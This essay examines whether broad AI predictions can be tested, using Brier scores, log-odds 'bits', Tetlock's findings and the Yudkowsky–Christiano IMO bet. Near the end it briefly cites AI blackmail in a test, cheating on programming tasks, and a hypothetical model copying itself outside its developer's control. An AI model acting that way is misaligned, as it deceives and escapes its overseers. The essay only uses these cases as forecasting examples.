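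In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked forecasters who would solve the next problem, with little dependence on when, so the question separates the direction of progress from the date unusually well. In November 2025 the 230 participants gave AI a 38% chance, which means they thought people were more likely to get there first. They were wrong, but much less wrong than Todd was about the date, because events given a 38% chance should happen more than five times as often as events given 7%. Even in mathematics, the direction may have been easier to foresee than the date, although two forecasts by different people are weak evidence.

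The survey answers also look odd when compared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey, reports a median of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That is 12 years before the median for solving a major mathematical problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because machines better than all mathematicians could still need years to solve a problem that has defeated everyone, but it would be strange for them to need 12. The median answer to a similar question, about when AI could automate every occupation, was 2098. The 56-year difference suggests that the respondents had no very definite date in mind.

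The sample also has limits. About 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. But researchers in the same series of surveys had done reasonably well before. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's median dates for 32 milestones with what AI had done about six years later, and concluded that the experts had predicted progress neither too fast nor too slow overall. Despite that record, researchers in the series made a very large mistake soon afterwards.

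#### Why so few people saw it coming

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. Armstrong and his colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, whose solution nobody could date in advance. Some of what looked like insight may have been closer to grind. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, used many ideas that people had already "toyed with" but never put together. He had not expected to see even that result in his lifetime.

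A few people foresaw the direction. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would completely revolutionise research in pure mathematics during the next century, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He was right, but his forecast covered a hundred years. Terence Tao was much more precise in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published before the Navier–Stokes result. He expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve some high-profile ones. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a prediction about AI in mathematics that Todd considers correct and that Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy".

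It is unclear how much this surprise should change other forecasts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The same ability could also speed up AI research, which involves a good deal of mathematics. Someone who moved all their forecasts 28 years earlier because of the proof would be assuming that every field resembles mathematics, and Brooks's robots are evidence against that.

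### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies scores pairs of predictions, one broad and one specific, made by the same person. Todd made both kinds, but he didn't pair them or give his claim about the four drivers a probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) comes closer in its design. For each of five subjects, including video games and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. But the tasks in each pair differ in difficulty, and both are specific.

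Counting successes would not settle the matter even with matched predictions, because a broad prediction always comes true at least as often as its own detailed versions. A better test would use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event probability $p$, and is perfectly calibrated, can expect a score of

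$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A broad prediction at 90% has an expected score of 0.09, and a detailed version at 9% has an expected score of about 0.08. The forecaster is doing about equally well on both, even though the broad prediction comes true ten times as often. The claim that people can predict the direction better than the details should therefore mean that their probabilities for broad claims are more accurate or more informative. Neither record can show this, because the State of AI Report gives only verdicts and Brooks gives only dates.

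Selection also distorts the record. Suppose 1,000 writers each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. About 11 of them will get at least nine right, and readers will hear much more about those 11 than about the rest. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay probably wasn't luck of this kind, but it may be partly why someone graded the essay, and people noticed Schmidt's prediction about mathematics again once it had come true. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite problem. It covers the loudest predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

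Tournaments and surveys avoid this by recording all answers in advance, but someone still has to choose the questions and the period. Benchmarks are popular because they are easy to grade, and companies work hard to improve their scores on them. Todd's 18 months came during an acceleration, so cautious people were bound to look bad. A review of self-driving cars since 2018 would make optimists look bad.

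In the 2022 tournament, participants who did well on near-term questions did not agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Agreement among the accurate forecasters would have given others more reason to trust their broad predictions. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

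## Whether broad predictions can be proved wrong

It should be easy to settle whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. "AI is going to change everything" is much harder to grade. Someone who said this in 2022 could cite the mathematical results of 2026 as proof. They could also explain away the lack of any large effect on employment, because they never said when everything would change.

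Critics object that broad predictions are often so vague that almost any outcome fits them, and that forecasters can wait for the outcome before deciding which parts of a forecast were "the shape" and which were "mere detail". For example, forecasters can call the date a detail if AI does what they described but arrives ten years late, or say the date was what mattered if it arrives on time but does something else.

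Choosing afterwards helps a forecaster a lot. Suppose a vague sentence has five reasonable readings, each with an independent 30% chance of coming true. A forecaster who has to pick one reading in advance will be right 30% of the time. For one who picks afterwards, the chance that at least one reading fits is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

or 83%. Vinge's several routes raised a probability in the same way, but he listed them beforehand.

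A broad prediction can still be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Kasparov will win" covers an enormous number of possible games, but a draw would refute it. Hayek accepted that pattern predictions are harder to refute than the predictions of physics, and he still named results that would have refuted his own.

The strongest recent version of the charge is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should have testable consequences for the models people already use. It calls a theory with consequences only for future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". It compares such a theory to the suspicion that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific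 evidence. The paper adds that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet have always maintained that the new evidence fits their theory. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the matter, because they run an AI company that their critics accuse of endangering the world, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

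They also write that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. This is hard to reconcile with the first charge, since a theory with no consequences for present models can't be wrong about them. Their case is better if they mean that the natural reading of the theory failed and its defenders then moved to one that can't yet be proved wrong. To know whether this happened, we would need a record of what Yudkowsky and Soares expected beforehand.

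### Tetlock on vague words and near misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into both problems when he began grading political experts in the 1980s. *Superforecasting*, his book with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes an American intelligence report from 1951 that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, they gave odds ranging from 20% to 80%. An analyst who writes "serious possibility" can take credit if the attack happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

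Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes an ancient example of a claim that no outcome can refute. The Roman physician Galen wrote that everyone who took a certain treatment soon recovered, except the people it didn't help.

Tetlock therefore asked his experts for probabilities. In the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made about 82,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. They usually assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than giving each outcome a one-third chance.

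He also went back to experts after the outcome was known and asked them to explain it. Those whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right, had been wrong only about the timing, or had been thwarted by an unforeseeable event. Those whose forecasts had come true were much less likely to say they had almost been wrong. Any of these explanations might be fair, but if forecasters use them only after failures, their records will look better than they are.

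People can also feel they were right about an event that none of them predicted. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the early 1980s American liberals worried that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards nearly everyone felt that events had confirmed their view. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

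Another part of Tetlock's study made this kind of reinterpretation easier to detect. He asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Those two estimates determine how much the outcome should shift someone's confidence from one view to the other. When the outcome favoured the rival view, the experts typically changed their minds less than they should have, given their own estimates.

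People who think the direction of AI progress is easier to predict than the details usually defend a failed forecast by saying they were only wrong about the timing. This is a good defence if they said beforehand that they were less sure of the timing. A forecaster who gave 90% to the direction and 9% to the detailed version has recorded which part was the detail. Without such numbers, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was less sure of the date all along or would have defended it just as readily. Tetlock said in a class discussion published by Edge (2015) that forecasting tournaments had shown people can score probability judgements even about messy political events. The difficulty of the subject is therefore not much of an excuse for making AI forecasts without numbers.

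### How much a prediction risks

A prediction deserves more credit the less other people expected it. One way to measure this is to compare the forecaster's probability, $p$, with a baseline probability, $q$, which could come from a rival, a market or a simple rule. If the event happens, the forecaster gains

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{q}$$

bits. If it doesn't happen, the change is

$$\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

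which is negative whenever the forecaster gave the event a higher probability than the baseline did. One bit means that the outcome was twice as likely under one set of probabilities as under the other. Someone who had considered the forecaster and the baseline equally trustworthy should then favour one of them by two to one.

| Claim | Forecaster | Baseline | If it comes true | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
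| AI will be better in five years | 99% | 97% | +0.03 bits | −1.58 bits |
| A claim that both sides doubt | 16% | 8% | +1 bit | −0.13 bits |

The first forecaster gains almost nothing by being right, because nearly everyone else was right too. They would need about 34 successes to gain as much as the second forecaster gains from one, and a single failure would cancel the gains from about 54. A safe prediction therefore carries some risk, but failure is so unlikely that we learn very little from a long run of successes.

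The second claim isn't a quick test either, because it will probably turn out false, and the forecaster will then lose only an eighth of a bit. If the forecasters' own probabilities are correct, the average gain is 0.013 bits for a claim of the first kind and 0.050 for one of the second. Reaching five bits, or odds of 32 to 1, would take about 375 independent claims of the first kind or 100 of the second.

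A broad prediction can score much higher when other people disagree with it. In November 2025 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium Prize Problem before people did. A public prediction of 90% would have scored 1.2 bits better than theirs when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, without naming the problem, the company or the year. It would have scored 2.6 bits worse if a human mathematician had solved one first.

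If the two probabilities are equal, the gain is zero whatever happens, and this is the main difficulty in Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with their critics. Both sides agree that companies train chatbots to be friendly. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares would have given a 95% chance that chatbots trained this way would act friendly, and Barnett and colleagues 98%. The friendly chatbots we see would then count against Yudkowsky and Soares by only 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky and Soares would have given 50%, the same chatbots would count against them by almost a full bit. As far as anyone can tell, Yudkowsky and Soares never wrote down a probability.

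The same gap weakens the evidence on the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, and write that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human things to do, but both sides are interpreting the cases after seeing them.

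Defenders of Yudkowsky have also answered that if two theories have the same consequences for the next five years, nothing in those years can refute one without refuting the other, so the critics' view is no more testable than his. This is true of two theories that agree, but it doesn't excuse a forecaster who allows for every outcome. Suppose one person says that an AI company will lose control of a model before 2030, a second says that none will, and a third says that either could happen and the catastrophe will come later. Only the third forecast can't be proved wrong by 2030. The third person may still be right, but can't cite what happens in those years as a reason for confidence.

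### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had this argument with Yudkowsky in a series of online conversations in late 2021. Both took the danger from AI seriously but disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that change would be gradual. The essay revisited some of Hanson's older arguments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected AI to affect the economy more and more over several years, while Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly normal until shortly before the end.

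Yudkowsky said that people who reasoned like Christiano kept being surprised, for instance by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano denied that either had surprised him much and offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, robotics and the revenue of language models. He complained that Yudkowsky criticised other people's records but made hardly any predictions that anyone could check before the end. Christiano argued that if the two agreed about everything until then, Yudkowsky couldn't claim the better record.

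Yudkowsky replied that his theory was about where AI would end up, and that he didn't think he knew much about the years in between. For the near future he would extend existing trends, as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, and in 2015, for example, he could not have picked out Go. Cotra, who was also in the conversation, pointed out that Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, not simply more uncertain, so he ought to disagree with other forecasters about something before it came.

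Yudkowsky in turn accused people who extrapolate of choosing the shape afterwards. He complained that "trend lines permit anything", because after a surprise somebody can always find a measure that had been rising smoothly all along. Christiano could answer this for Go because his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he first estimated that DeepMind's programs were about five years ahead of that trend, and by the end of the discussion his best guess was ten. Even with a line drawn in advance, they still had to decide how large a departure from it counts as a surprise.

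They also disagreed about what Moravec had predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky remembered a prediction of human-level AI in about 2010, while Christiano thought the date was about 2030. When they looked it up, they found that Moravec had expected computers powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010 in the form of a $10 million supercomputer, and in 2030 in the form of a $1,000 personal computer. A grader could use either date, and Moravec would look much better with one than with the other.

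#### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

After a lot of searching, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear disagreement that time would settle. It was about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and said at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking at past contests and noticing that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold.

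In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Treating Yudkowsky's probability of "at least 16%" as exactly 16%, Christiano calculated that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credibility if an AI won gold, and that Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

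Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions, still disagreed about what would count. Under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one argued that a new model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. Christiano ruled that by then only the 2025 contest counted. In a later comment, he said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems, fully and correctly, for gold.

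In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced models that had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points, according to the company's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The Manifold question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

#### How much the result tells

If we had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally and counted only this bet, we should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of our confidence. Christiano at first suggested roughly this weighting but withdrew the advice because neither of them had thought about the question for more than a few hours. One reader suggested that a sensible observer would increase Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

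Yudkowsky also thought the event would probably not happen. He won because he was less sure of this than Christiano was. Others were even less sure than Yudkowsky. A reader of Christiano's post gave the event a 30% chance, which scores 0.9 bits higher than Yudkowsky's forecast.

The contest was a noisy test. Before it took place, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how hard people find the problems, and different problems are hard for AI. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Five was just enough for gold, so if one of those five had been a little harder, Christiano would have won the bet even though the models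 were the same.

More importantly, the bet barely tested their main disagreement. Christiano had said in advance that if he lost to Yudkowsky, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would also take the loss as some evidence that he was too sure of his picture of the future. But he didn't think it would show much about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is smooth in fields where companies invest heavily, since theorem proving had never been one.

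Christiano had made a second, more confident prediction, which nobody bet against. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless the problems' subjects met certain conditions, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024 Google DeepMind's programs solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But that problem was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, so under his rule the hardest was problem 3, which the programs failed to solve. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, which neither model solved. Christiano was right, but he gained no credit against Yudkowsky, who had never given a number.

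#### The signs they named for the main dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that would bear on their main dispute. Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it doubled within one. This prediction is broad and has no date, but a one-year doubling that came first would refute it. Yudkowsky thought nobody would be left to discuss that result, so he asked Christiano to name less impressive things that shouldn't happen before the four-year doubling.

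One of Christiano's answers was automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help. The AI agents of 2026 can do many such experiments, although when Kapoor and colleagues gave agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing much more slowly. This seems to support Yudkowsky, though Christiano could reasonably dispute it because he made the remark in passing and never specified which experiments he meant or how well the AI had to do them.

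Yudkowsky specified what would count as evidence against his view. If spending on particular projects to build AGI passed $50 billion, he said, an observer should begin to suspect that the world was a little more like Christiano describes. At $10 trillion, the evidence for Christiano might be as strong as 20 to 1. Five technology companies are likely to invest a total of more than $800 billion in 2026, and the data centres planned in the United States would cost about $10 trillion by 2032. This favours Christiano, but how strongly depends on whether data centres that many companies build for many customers count as a particular project.

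### Writing a broad prediction that can fail

The problems with these informal signs suggest what a broad prediction needs to be testable. Its author has to say beforehand which outcomes would refute it, and choose either a deadline or a trigger, meaning an event that starts the test. A rival also has to give it a different probability, because otherwise the author deserves no credit if it comes true. The prediction doesn't have to name the company, the product or the method.

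"AI will transform the economy" meets none of these conditions. A better version would be:

> Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses will grow by an average of at least 4% a year from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, according to the figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in March 2032.

That is about twice the average growth rate since the Second World War. The claim is still broad, because the growth could come from any industry and any company's models. But average growth of 3.9% would refute it, however impressive the models had become. The claim doesn't require proof that AI caused the growth, because people could argue about that for years. This leaves a small chance that the forecast will come true for reasons other than AI.

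A natural rival would be someone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects institutions to slow AI down. Suppose the forecaster gives the claim 30% and the rival gives it 5%. The forecaster gains 2.6 bits on the rival if the claim comes true and loses 0.4 bits if it fails. Anyone who thinks AI could transform the economy without raising measured productivity should object to the wording now rather than in 2032.

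A trigger suits predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow". The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already contains one, and the prediction would be refuted if people were still alive and in charge ten years after somebody built a superintelligence. But people would first have to agree on what counts as a superintelligence, and if the prediction is right, no one will be alive to check it. To give people a test they could use in time, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to add an earlier event whose likelihood they and their critics disagree about. For example, they could publish a probability that before 2030 an AI model will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there for a month. Barnett and colleagues could then publish their own.
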